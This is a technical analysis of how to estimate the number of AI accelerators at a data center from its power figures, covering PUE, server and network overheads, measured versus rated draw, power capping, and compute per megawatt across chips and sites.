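The study's standard example has 100,000 H100 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight. Each server draws at most 8.5 kW, so the computing equipment draws at most 106 MW. The study gives the required supply as roughly 131 MW, 1.23 times the equipment's maximum draw. Removing the 5% margin leaves a 99th-percentile PUE of about 1.17.

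An outsider who starts from a site's contracted power should divide by 1.23, because that figure includes the margin, which does not run any chips. This divisor is close to Epoch AI's 1.2 for hyperscalers. It is probably optimistic for other operators, since the study picks the cooling system with the lowest yearly PUE at each location. The study also uses the same modelling framework as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so its low value is not independent support for the laboratory's 1.14.

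### How much the choice matters

Raising the PUE from 1.1 to 1.4 cuts the number of chips by 1 − 1.1/1.4, or 21%, which at the 1 GW site means 341,000 accelerators instead of 434,000. Anyone who knows only the site's facility power has to allow for at least this much error.

Knowing the operator, the climate and the type of cooling can reduce the uncertainty by half or more. For a mature Google site with cooling towers in a mild climate, a peak PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 would be reasonable, and the chip count would be only 8% lower at 1.2 than at 1.1. For a colocation site with air-cooled chillers in a hot climate, 1.3 to 1.5 would be more suitable, and the chip count would be 13% lower at the top of that range than at the bottom. These ranges are judgments based on the values above, because operators publish too few peak figures to test them.

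The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, fits the second description, and Epoch AI identified its cooling units as air-cooled chillers. Dividing its planned 3.0 kW of facility power per GPU by the 2.09 kW of IT power in the earlier example gives a peak PUE of 1.43, if the other overheads are right.

The relevant operator is the company that runs the building, which may not be the company named in the news. Davis (2024), in *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms*, points out that a hyperscaler's cloud customers may have their work run in a colocation partner's building with a higher PUE. Using a PUE of 1.2 for such a site when the true value is 1.4 would overstate its chip count by 17%. Analysts who estimate IT power directly from the cooling equipment avoid this error, because they use peak PUE only to calculate facility power from IT power.

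## How many watts does one accelerator need, counting its server, network and storage?

An outsider can estimate how many chips a site holds by dividing its IT power by the IT power that one accelerator needs. A GB200 GPU has a TDP of 1.2 kW but needs about 2.09 kW once its share of the server, network and storage is included. Other chips need roughly 0.9 kW to 3.6 kW by the same measure. A site with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 69,000 H100 GPUs, or about 28,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs at their highest power setting.

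These ratings are for planning. NVIDIA defines TDP as a power level for designing cooling and infrastructure, and cautions that it does not predict how much power a workload will draw, which is usually less.

### From the chip to the server

Many AI servers are boxes with eight accelerators, but a GB200 NVL72 fills a rack. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a page of the system's user guide, lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs). Nine more trays hold NVLink switches, which connect all 72 GPUs at high speed. The rack also has network cards, solid-state drives, two small management switches, and power shelves that convert alternating current to direct current. Epoch AI treats the entire rack as the server, so it counts the NVLink switches' power as server power.

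The server maker HPE puts the rack's power at 132 kW, of which liquid cooling removes 115 kW and air 17 kW. The total works out to 1,833 W for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. Dividing that by the GPU's TDP of 1,200 W gives a server overhead of 1.53.

The hardware seller Exxact lists a TDP of 2,700 W for a GB200 superchip, which has two GPUs and one CPU. Subtracting 2,400 W for the GPUs leaves 300 W for the CPU, presumably including its memory. This makes it possible to split the rack's power roughly into layers:

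| Layer | Power per rack | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 86.4 kW | 1,200 W |
| 36 CPUs | 10.8 kW | 150 W |
| NVLink switches, network cards, drives, fans and conversion losses | 34.8 kW | 483 W |
| **Server power** | **132 kW** | **1,833 W** |
| Share of switches, storage and management machines outside the rack | 18 kW | 250 W |
| **IT power** | **150 kW** | **2,083 W** |

The 132 kW figure is at the high end. Nvidia's user guide gives approximately 120 kW for the same kind of rack, which would lower the server overhead to 1.39. The difference may arise because 132 kW is the limit of the power supply. The rack has eight power shelves of 33 kW each, but half are spares, and the other four can deliver exactly 132 kW. Counting all eight shelves would give 264 kW and double the estimated power per GPU.

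### Switches, storage and management machines

The IT overhead of 1.14 comes from the DGX SuperPOD, a reference design for GB200 clusters by NVIDIA (2025). Its building block is a "scalable unit" of eight racks with 576 GPUs, for which NVIDIA gives a TDP of 1.2 MW. The racks need 132 kW each, or 1,056 kW in total, so the whole unit needs 1,200 / 1,056, or 1.14, times as much as the racks alone. The other 144 kW powers the storage system, the machines that manage the cluster, and the switches that connect the racks.

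Nvidia's 1.2 MW is a round number. If the true value is between 1.15 and 1.25 MW, the IT overhead is between 1.09 and 1.18. The overhead also depends on rack power, and at 120 kW per rack it would be 1.25.

However, the uncertainty about rack power does not affect an estimate that starts from IT power. A lower rack figure reduces the server overhead and raises the IT overhead by the same proportion, so their product stays at 1.74, which depends only on the chip's TDP and the 1.2 MW for the whole unit. The rack figure does matter for an estimate that starts from server power, because 100 MW would supply 60,000 GPUs at 120 kW per rack but only 54,500 at 132 kW.

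Vertiv (2025), a maker of power and cooling equipment, has published a layout for GB200 racks. It allows 130 kW for each of eight compute racks and 14 kW for each of eight network and storage racks, or 1,152 kW in total. This gives an IT overhead of 1.11 and 2,000 W of IT power per GPU, 4% below the 2,090 W calculated from Epoch AI's factors. The layout follows Nvidia's SuperPOD, so it is only partly independent evidence.

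Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the IT overhead a median of 1.14 and a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35, a wider range than these designs suggest. The 1 GW site in the earlier example would support 389,000 GPUs at an overhead of 1.00, 341,000 at the median and 288,000 at 1.35. A large cluster's true overhead must be above 1.00 because it needs at least some switches outside its servers. But a server rating with a generous margin could cover those switches' power, so the effective value could be close to 1.00. The upper end allows for sites with much more storage or networking than Nvidia's design.

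### How the network changes with cluster size and design

A larger cluster needs more switches, but it can also share some machines among more GPUs. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Yang, 2025), by a systems architect at Nvidia, gives power figures for clusters of GB300 GPUs, the successor to the GB200. It splits each total into two parts, which appear to be the GPU racks and all the other equipment.

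| GPUs | GPU racks | Other equipment | IT overhead | IT power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1.1 MW | 0.15 MW | 1.14 | 2,170 W |
| 1,152 | 2.2 MW | 0.27 MW | 1.12 | 2,144 W |
| 2,304 | 4.4 MW | 0.52 MW | 1.12 | 2,135 W |
| 4,608 | 8.8 MW | 1.02 MW | 1.12 | 2,131 W |
| 9,216 | 17.6 MW | 2.0 MW | 1.11 | 2,127 W |

IT power per GPU falls by only 2% as the cluster grows sixteenfold, so cluster size has little effect within this range. The 1.14 figure is slightly too high for the larger clusters.

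If the GB300 network is similar to the one in the GB200 reference design, the fall probably comes from storage and management machines that do not have to double whenever the cluster does. Switches would not explain it, because the GB200 design never needs fewer of them per GPU as the cluster grows. In that design, 576 GPUs need 56 switches in two layers for the main network between racks. Doubling the cluster adds a third layer and brings the number to 130, which is 16% more per GPU. From there to 9,216 GPUs, the number of switches per GPU stays constant.

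Yang's figures stop at 9,216 GPUs, while each of the clusters online at Colossus 2 has about 110,000. A network that large may need another layer of switches, or switches with more ports, so the slight downward trend may not hold at that size.

Newer switches can considerably reduce the number a network needs. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for Rubin servers connects 9,216 GPUs with 192 switches in two layers, whereas the GB200 design needs 1,040 in three. Each switch that connects directly to servers has 144 cables, half to servers and half to the layer above. A switch with more ports uses more power, so the network's power use must fall by a smaller proportion than its switch count.

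The IT overhead also depends on the intended work. Nvidia's GB200 design lets all GPUs communicate between racks at full speed at once, which is useful for a single large training run. An owner who mainly runs inference on small groups of GPUs could manage with fewer switches. For storage, Nvidia suggests a read speed of 40 gigabytes per second for each unit of eight racks for ordinary language model training, and 125 for training on several kinds of data, such as text and images. These choices could raise or lower the overhead, and satellite images don't show them.

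### Watts per chip by generation

The table applies the same calculation to each generation. Server power for the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 comes from Epoch AI, which divides the power of the most common server for each chip by the number of GPUs in it. IT power is server power times 1.14, except in the last two rows.

| Accelerator | TDP | Server power per chip | Server overhead | IT power per chip |
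|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 812.5 W | 2.03 | 926 W |
| H100 | 700 W | 1,275 W | 1.82 | 1,453 W |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 1,833 W | 1.53 | 2,090 W |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 1,944 W | 1.39 | 2,216 W |
| Rubin, highest setting | 2,300 W (reported) | 3,153 W | 1.37 | 3,594 W |
| Trainium2 | No official figure | No official figure | Unknown | 871 W (estimate) |
| Google TPUs | Varies by model | Not estimated separately | Unknown | TDP × 1.74 |

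The server overhead falls from 2.03 to 1.37 because the power draw of GPUs has grown faster than that of the equipment around them. From the A100 to Rubin, the GPU's power rating rose almost sixfold, while the power for the rest of the server about doubled, from 412 W to 853 W per GPU. The A100 and H100 servers in the table also rely on air cooling, which takes more fan power.

The 1.53 multiplier is specific to the GB200. Applying it to the H100 would give a server power of 1,071 W per chip instead of 1,275 W and overstate the number of chips by 19%. Applying it to the GB300 would understate the number by 9%.

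The GB300's overhead of 1.39 may be somewhat too low. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, the GPU can draw at most 1,400 W, up from 1,200 W for the GB200. The increase would add 14.4 kW to a rack of 72 GPUs, but the server power in the table rises by only 8 kW, from 132 to 140 kW. Yang lists two power levels for the GPU racks, apparently sustained and peak, which work out to about 138 and 150 kW per rack. The table's 140 kW is close to the sustained level, so it is probably not the power needed when every GPU reaches its maximum at once.

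Servers with the same generation of GPU also differ in power per GPU. The DGX B300 is an air-cooled server with eight GPUs of the GB300's generation, which Nvidia calls "Blackwell Ultra". Yang gives its TDP as 14.5 kW, or 1,813 W per GPU, which is 7% less than in the GB300 rack. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the B300 puts four of these servers in a rack of about 56 kW, or 1,750 W per GPU. If a report says only that a site has Blackwell Ultra chips, the power per GPU is therefore uncertain by about 10%.

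### Rubin and its power settings

With Rubin, the owner's choice of power setting affects the watts per GPU more than the exact overheads do. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is again a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia gives the rack a TDP of 227 kW at "MaxP", the highest GPU power setting, or 3,153 W per GPU, the figure in the table. The "MaxQ" setting limits the GPUs to the power at which they do the most work per watt. Hashrate Index, a computing hardware site, gives about 190 kW per rack for MaxQ, or 2,639 W per GPU. A site could power 19% more GPUs at MaxQ, though each would be slower.

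Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised the chip's TDP from 1.8 to 2.3 kW before it went on sale. Using the older rating with the same overheads would overestimate the number of chips at a given site by 28%. Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs in servers of eight. A rack of about 225 kW holds eight of these servers, so each of the 64 GPUs accounts for 3,516 W, 12% more than in the larger system.

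Two published figures for whole sites are much further apart. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the server maker Supermicro allows 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs, or 4.34 kW each. The 16 racks need 3.63 MW at the highest setting, and an IT overhead factor of 1.14 brings that to 4.14 MW. If the 5 MW is facility power, the implied peak PUE is 1.21, which is plausible for a new liquid-cooled site. At this rate, 100 MW would support about 23,000 GPUs.

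Nvidia, however, advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 MW, or 2.5 kW per GPU for everything. That is less than the server alone needs at the highest setting. The figure assumes MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for designing a site around a fixed power budget and moving power between racks as their needs change. Nvidia claims MaxLPS allows up to 40% more GPUs in the same site power, a gain that includes savings from warmer cooling water.

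A site built this way could contain 40,000 GPUs, but they could not all run at full power at once. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less spare power to share than inference does. Multiplying 40,000 by each chip's peak speed would therefore overstate the compute available for a training run. The lower count of 23,000 is safer for that calculation, although it would understate the number of chips in the building.

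### TPUs and Trainium

Analysts can calculate server power per Nvidia accelerator by dividing a rack's rated power by the number of accelerators in it. They have less information about Google and Amazon hardware because those companies design their own chips and servers. For TPUs and other non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the TDP by 1.74, the combined overhead from the GB200. A TPU with a TDP of 1,000 W would have an estimated IT power of 1,740 W.

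This shortcut can be unreliable because combined overhead varies even among Nvidia's own chips. It is 2.08 for the H100 and 1.58 for the GB300. Using 1.74 for a TPU system would overstate the number of chips by 19% if the system resembled an H100 server, and understate it by 9% if it resembled a GB300 rack. Google's network also differs from Nvidia's, so the TPU system's true overhead could fall outside the range of 1.58 to 2.08.

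Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 chip needs 871 W of IT power, and notes that Amazon has not published official specifications. A 500 W chip with a combined overhead of 1.742 would need exactly that much, so the estimate probably relies on the same shortcut. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 15% to 20% in the chip's computing speed per watt. If all of that error were in the power figure, the 90% interval would be 726 to 1,025 W.

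Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.2 GW of IT power. Amazon gave no power figure for those chips, so its disclosure can't be used to check the 871 W figure. A check would require both the chip count and the power of the same cluster. SpaceX has published both for three clusters of Nvidia GPUs.

### Checking the table against SpaceX's filing

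SpaceX's securities filing gives about 130 MW of "compute power" for 100,000 H100s, about 210 MW for 110,000 GB200s, and 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s. Dividing the power by the number of chips gives these results:

| Chip | Power per chip in the filing | Server power in the table | Filing compared with server power | Filing compared with IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.30 kW | 1.275 kW | 2% higher | 11% lower |
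| GB200 | 1.91 kW | 1.833 kW | 4% higher | 9% lower |
| GB300 | 2.00 kW | 1.944 kW | 3% higher | 10% lower |

All three values are close to server power, and rounding could account for the differences. If SpaceX's 210 MW was rounded to the nearest ten and the true number of GB200s was 112,000, the power per chip could be as low as 1.83 kW. The agreement across two generations of servers is good evidence that the server figures are about right. It also supports Epoch AI's view that "compute power" means server power.

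The filing isn't enough to confirm the IT overhead, though. If "compute power" covers all the computing equipment, the clusters have IT overheads of only 1.02 to 1.04 relative to the server ratings. That would be unusually low compared with Nvidia's designs, but within Epoch AI's range. SpaceX may also have calculated its power figures from the same server ratings, in which case the figures would show how it plans its sites but give little evidence of how much power the servers use.

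Epoch AI's own figures for the H100 also differ slightly. Its profile of Colossus 1 gives 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW each, while its documentation on chip users gives 1.453 kW. This 4% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the IT overhead.

### The superchip counting trap

A GB200 superchip contains two GPUs, so a journalist who looks it up might reasonably double a reported number of GB200s, even when that number already counts individual GPUs. Sellers' descriptions can add to the confusion. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's product page, describes a GB300 superchip as having four GPUs and two CPUs, with 18 superchips in a rack, but four GPUs and two CPUs are the contents of a whole compute tray. Each GPU also consists of two large pieces of silicon, which Lockwood describes as two GPUs. Counting those pieces would give 144 "GPUs" in a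 rack of 72.

A power figure usually settles the question. The table shows what SpaceX's 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW would imply under each way of counting.

| Meaning of one "GB200" | GPUs in the cluster | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One of a GPU's two pieces of silicon | 55,000 | 3.82 kW |
| One GPU | 110,000 | 1.91 kW |
| A superchip with two GPUs | 220,000 | 0.95 kW |
| A compute tray with four GPUs | 440,000 | 0.48 kW |

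The power per GPU comes close to the expected 1.83 kW only if each GB200 is a single GPU. If each GB200 had two GPUs, each GPU would have 0.95 kW for itself and its share of the server, less than the 1.2 kW rating of the GPU alone. The same check works for the Stargate campus in Abilene, whose plans allow 3.0 kW of facility power per GB200. If each GB200 were a superchip with two GPUs, each GPU would have only 1.5 kW, which would not cover its server power, let alone cooling.

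The same mistake is possible with TDP. Exxact's 2,700 W figure is for a superchip, and an analyst who entered it in the formula as the rating of one GPU would get only 44% of the correct number of GPUs. 2,700 W works for counting superchips, but the server overhead is then 1.36 (3,667 / 2,700) instead of 1.53, because the rating already includes the CPU.

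## How far does actual draw fall below rated power?

A server with eight H100 GPUs is rated at 10.2 kW, but in published measurements of AI training it averaged 4.6 to 7.8 kW and never exceeded 8.8 kW. An analyst who divides a site's metered power by the rated watts per chip will therefore get too few chips. An operator who knows what the chips actually draw can also install more of them than the ratings would allow.

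A server's rating is generally the sum of the maximum power of all its components, as Smith and colleagues explain. The components rarely all reach their maximum at once, so the server rarely draws its rated power. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a grid planner in Virginia says the biggest problem in working with AI training sites is not knowing how much power a site that claims to be 100 MW will really use.

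### H100 servers during training

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The measurements came from the rack's power distribution units, so they include the fans, CPUs and memory as well as the GPUs. The team trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, with batches of 512 and then 4,096 images, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about pictures.

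They also ran a stress test that loaded the GPUs, CPUs and memory as heavily as possible. Even then, the server peaked at 8.48 kW, 83% of its rating. If the GPUs were drawing their full 5.6 kW, the rest of the server was using about 2.9 kW of the 4.6 kW the rating allows for it.

Newkirk and colleagues combined the three Brookhaven training runs with six from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that had submitted power readings to the MLPerf industry benchmark.

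| Training run | Servers | Average power | Share of rating | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 64 | 7.67 kW | 75% | 8.45 kW |
| Llama, 70 billion | 64 | 5.91 kW | 58% | 8.76 kW |
| Llama, 70 billion | 8 | 7.73 kW | 76% | 8.73 kW |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1 | 6.78 kW | 66% | 7.32 kW |
| Llama, 13 billion (Brookhaven) | 1 | 7.79 kW | 76% | 8.42 kW |
| ResNet | 8 | 6.36 kW | 62% | 7.89 kW |
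| ResNet | 1 | 6.76 kW | 66% | 6.88 kW |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 (Brookhaven) | 1 | 5.76 kW | 56% | 6.48 kW |
| ResNet, batches of 512 (Brookhaven) | 1 | 4.60 kW | 45% | 5.02 kW |

The GPT-3 run is the closest to frontier training. The low average for Llama on 64 servers is probably misleading, because the run took only about two minutes and startup must have taken much of that time. The maximums depend partly on how often power was measured. Sustainable Metal Cloud took a reading about every two seconds, while Brookhaven's readings were at least a minute apart and could have missed short peaks.

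Newkirk and colleagues fitted a curve to the data to predict average power for other training runs. For language models, the curve starts at the idle power of 1.86 kW and approaches 8.75 kW as each server does more arithmetic per training step. For a hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 H100s, it predicts 7.3 kW per server, or 72% of the rating. Energy estimates from the curve were off by about 11% on average for the runs used to fit it and 5% for four others. Estimates from the server's rating were off by 37% on average, and estimates from the GPUs' TDP alone, which leaves out the rest of the server, were off by 27%.

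The largest run in the data used 512 GPUs, whereas frontier developers use tens of thousands. GPUs in larger runs may spend more time waiting for the network, which would lower their average power draw.

### Blackwell measurements

Whole-server measurements are harder to find for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the GPUs alone, in servers with eight B200s (1,000 W each) or eight B300s (1,100 W each). While training ViT-Large, a large image model, the B200 averaged 93% of its rated power (TDP) and the B300 92%. While training ResNet-50, they averaged 58% and 46%. ViT-Large mostly runs a few large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip busy, while ResNet-50 runs many small operations with gaps between them. Large language models also rely on large matrix multiplications, so their power draw during training is probably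 closer to ViT-Large's.

The study measured only one GPU per server, using Nvidia's built-in power readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an error of about ±5% for such readings.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta limited each GPU to 1,020 W instead of the full 1,200 W and ran a language-model-style training benchmark. During the benchmark, racks of 36 GPUs typically drew close to their power budget of about 49 kW. That is 1.37 kW per GPU, or 75% of the 1.83 kW per GPU at which Nvidia rates its own GB200 rack.

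This is close to the H100 result, but the comparison is rough. Meta's power limit accounts for part of the reduction, but its racks have twice as many CPUs per GPU as Nvidia's design, which adds power. Blackwell racks without a limit may run closer to their rating than H100 servers do, because GPUs make up a larger share of total power.

### Why the draw varies

Training alternates between computing and waiting. In the eight-server Llama run, power dropped on all servers at once whenever the GPUs synchronised results, saved updated weights or loaded new data. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the power draw of an 80,000-chip cluster could swing by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds.

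Swings this large can disturb the grid, so Meta fills the gaps with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 W per GPU. This steadies the load but raises average draw without training the model any faster. High power draw is therefore weak evidence of useful work or a high MFU.

GPUs also draw less power when they are waiting for memory. In the Brookhaven run with batches of 512 images, the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, probably because small batches required frequent memory transfers. With batches of 4,096, the server drew more power but finished in about 5 hours instead of 27, using a quarter of the energy.

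Server failures lower average draw further. If failures halt a run 5% of the time and the working servers idle at 1.86 kW, their average falls from 7.3 kW to 7.0 kW.

Power draw follows a different pattern during inference. The GPUs compute intensively while they process a user's prompt, then generate the answer one word or word fragment at a time. Memory speed limits this second phase, and its power draw is flat, according to *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026). Demand also rises and falls with the number of users, and companies need enough servers for the busiest hours.

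Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers average 80% of their maximum computing intensity for training, but only 20% for inference by 2030. Under those assumptions, an H100 server that draws 7.8 kW when busy and 1.86 kW when idle would average 6.6 kW for training and 3.0 kW for inference, or 65% and 30% of its rated power.

The inference figure is very uncertain, and there is little public data to settle it. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach half the rating at some sites, because operators keep servers in a more active state so they respond faster. In that case, the inference server would average 5.6 kW, or 55% of its rating.

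### Average load of whole sites

Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the 96 sites in its database, which have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 GW, would average about 12 to 16 GW. The 72% predicted for a busy H100 server is within the 60% to 80% range. A site that mostly runs inference could be well below that range if Smith and colleagues are right about utilisation.

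Smith and colleagues also estimate that US data centers use only about 50% of their grid connection capacity on average. That figure is lower partly because operators request spare capacity for reliability. Multiplying a grid connection by 60% to 80% could therefore overestimate a site's consumption.

### Counting chips from metered power

Suppose the computing equipment at a site full of H100s uses about 613,000 MWh a year, an average of 70 MW of IT power. The table converts this into a number of chips under four assumptions about the power of an eight-GPU server. In each row, the IT power per chip is the server's power divided by eight, multiplied by the IT overhead of 1.14.

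| Assumed server power | IT power per chip | Chips at 70 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 kW (rating) | 1,453 W | 48,200 |
| 7.79 kW (highest measured average) | 1,110 W | 63,100 |
| 7.3 kW (predicted for a large training run) | 1,040 W | 67,300 |
| 6.12 kW (60% of the rating) | 872 W | 80,300 |

If the servers average 7.3 kW, an analyst who uses the rating misses 19,100 chips, or 28% of the total. Assuming that every chip draws its maximum gives too low a count because it takes more chips to reach 70 MW when each one draws less. The measured figure could still be slightly too high, since Newkirk and colleagues included network power in their multi-server data and the factor of 1.14 partly counts it again. Without that factor, the result would be 76,700 chips.

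The opposite mistake is to divide a site's capacity by its chips' average draw. At rated power, 67,300 H100s need 98 MW of IT capacity. Dividing that capacity by the average draw of 1,040 W would give about 94,000 chips, 40% too many. Average draw is the right divisor for metered consumption, but capacity should be divided by the watts per chip that the operator planned for. The same distinction applies to cooling and conversion losses. If the meter covers the whole facility for a year, the right divisor is the ordinary annual PUE rather than peak PUE.

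### Fitting more chips into the same power

An operator can plan for well below the rated power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a measured maximum of 8.5 kW per H100 server instead of the rated 10.2 kW, which allows 20% more servers on the same supply. Two Sustainable Metal Cloud runs exceeded 8.5 kW by about 3%, but the study's 5% safety margin would cover that.

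The racks at Brookhaven show the same effect on a small scale. Each holds five servers with a combined rating of 51 kW and has spare power beyond that for redundancy. Six servers at the highest measured draw would need 50.9 kW, so Latif and colleagues conclude that each rack has room for a sixth.

Operators can install more equipment on the same power supply by combining oversubscription with power capping. Oversubscription means installing equipment that could together draw more power than the supply provides, on the assumption that it will rarely all peak at once. Power capping limits how much each chip may draw. The limits can be permanent, or a control system can lower them only when total draw gets too high. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study of how heat affects groups of GPUs, reports that operators widely use oversubscription in production.

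Vercellino and colleagues summarise a study of cloud data centers that found about 21% headroom for oversubscription in inference but only 3% in training. POLCA, the control system from that study, let operators add about 30% more inference capacity while slowing the chips very little. Training headroom can be as small as 3% even when average draw is near 75% of the rating, because a power supply has to handle peaks and servers in one training run tend to peak together.

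Newer inference studies adjust GPU power caps to the workload. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) gives a server with eight 750 W GPUs a shared budget of 4,800 W instead of 6,000 W and moves power to the GPUs that need it most. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that cutting a B200 server's average draw by 22.6% would make room for about 29% more copies of the model in the same power budget (1 / 0.774 = 1.29). That result comes from single servers, and a whole site would also have to keep its peak draw within the budget.

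Meta's site is the best-documented case for training. Before the GPUs arrived, its engineers simulated how a lower power limit would affect the whole cluster:

| Limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Training speed of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | Baseline | Baseline |
| 1,000 W | 5% lower | 9% higher |
| 900 W | 12% lower | 6% higher |

The loss per GPU is small at first because the lower power limit slows only some of the work. Communication between GPUs hardly depends on the limit, and memory speed stays the same down to about 1,000 W. Below that, memory slows as well, by 15% at 800 W.

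Meta planned for 960 W per GPU, which made room for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. It expected the 16% increase in GPUs to raise training speed by about 11%. Network limits later reduced the number to about 83,000. Meta also assumed that other parts would run below their maximum power, such as 90% for the switches inside the rack and 60% for the drives. It then subtracted roughly another tenth because the parts are unlikely to all peak at once. Together, these reductions lowered the planned power per rack from 72.1 kW to 49.2 kW.

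Measurements after installation showed that the plan had been slightly too cautious. The rack sensors overstated power, so Meta corrected their readings using more accurate sensors further up the supply. It then raised the limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2% to 3%.

A control system called Dimmer added about another 2%. It averages power over seven seconds and gradually lowers the GPU power limits when a circuit reaches 97% of its capacity. This is fast enough because circuit breakers tolerate a short overload. Dimmer reduces power across all the racks on that circuit, since one slow GPU would hold up the others in the same training run.

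An outsider dividing this site's power by the rated power per GPU would have undercounted its GPUs by 14%. The site's 150 MW appears to be IT power, because it equals Meta's usual allowance of 2.5 MW of computing equipment for each of the 60 main switchboards. Dividing 150 MW by the 2.09 kW of rated IT power per GB200 gives about 72,000 GPUs. The error in computing power would be somewhat smaller, because each of Meta's GPUs runs a little below full speed.

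## How much computing does a megawatt buy when the chip type is uncertain?

An outsider can use the watts per chip only if they also know which chip a site holds. One megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e if the site has H100s and about 1,210 if it has GB200s. Computing per megawatt varies even more across whole sites, because some hold chips less efficient than the H100 and others mix several generations.

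### Computing per megawatt by chip

Two numbers for each chip give its computing per megawatt:

> H100e per MW = 1,000,000 W / IT power per chip × H100e per chip

A GB200 needs 2,090 W of IT power, so one megawatt supports 478 of them. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, for a total of about 1,210 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1.299e15 8-bit operations per second, or 0.66 H100e, but needs about 871 W.

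| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips per MW | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 | 688 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W (estimate) | 0.66 | 1,148 | 754 |
| Google TPUs, fleet average | Varies | Varies | Varies | About 1,009 |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 451 | 1,140 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 478 | 1,210 |

The Trainium2 figure is the least certain of the single-chip values. Epoch AI's 90% interval is roughly 640 to 900 H100e per MW, so Trainium2 could provide slightly less computing per megawatt than the H100. The GB300 provides 6% less 8-bit computing per megawatt than the GB200 because it needs more power but has the same peak 8-bit speed.

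### Computing per megawatt by site

Epoch AI's data center directory lists computing capacity and IT power for each site. Epoch AI updates the entries separately, so these figures date from different months of 2026.

| Site | Entry updated | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | Basis for the chip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 6 November | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 | Huawei's chip sales |
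| Colossus 1 | 16 June | 276,000 | 340 MW | 812 | Company statements |
| Google Omaha | 3 September | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 | Google's chip purchases |
| Colossus 2 | 12 August | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 | SpaceX's filing |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 3 September | 904,000 | 395 MW | 2,289 | Partly chips not yet installed |

Someone who knew only each data center's power and assumed both used H100s would estimate 117,000 H100e for Horinger, which is 44% too high, and 651,000 H100e for Colossus 2, which is 41% too low.

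*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It has only 5.6 times as much IT power, so the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the chips.

Empty racks don't explain Horinger's low computing per megawatt, because the 170 MW estimate already adjusts for them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* starts with the 286 MW that the cooling equipment on the site's four AI buildings could support, multiplies capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, and counts only the three buildings already running. Divided among about 112,000 Ascend chips, 170 MW is 1.51 kW per chip. That is slightly more than an H100 needs, but Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at the site, has only 0.76 times the H100's peak speed. The power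 figure is plausible, since *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's large CloudMatrix systems would use about 23 MW, or 1.44 kW each.

Ranking sites by power can also put them in the wrong order of computing capacity. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first, at 1,037 MW of IT power. If all its chips are Trainium2, it has about 780,000 H100e, 30% less than Colossus 2 has with 946 MW.

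Google's Omaha site shows the same effect within one campus. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns 79 MW of IT power to every building:

| Building | Opening | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

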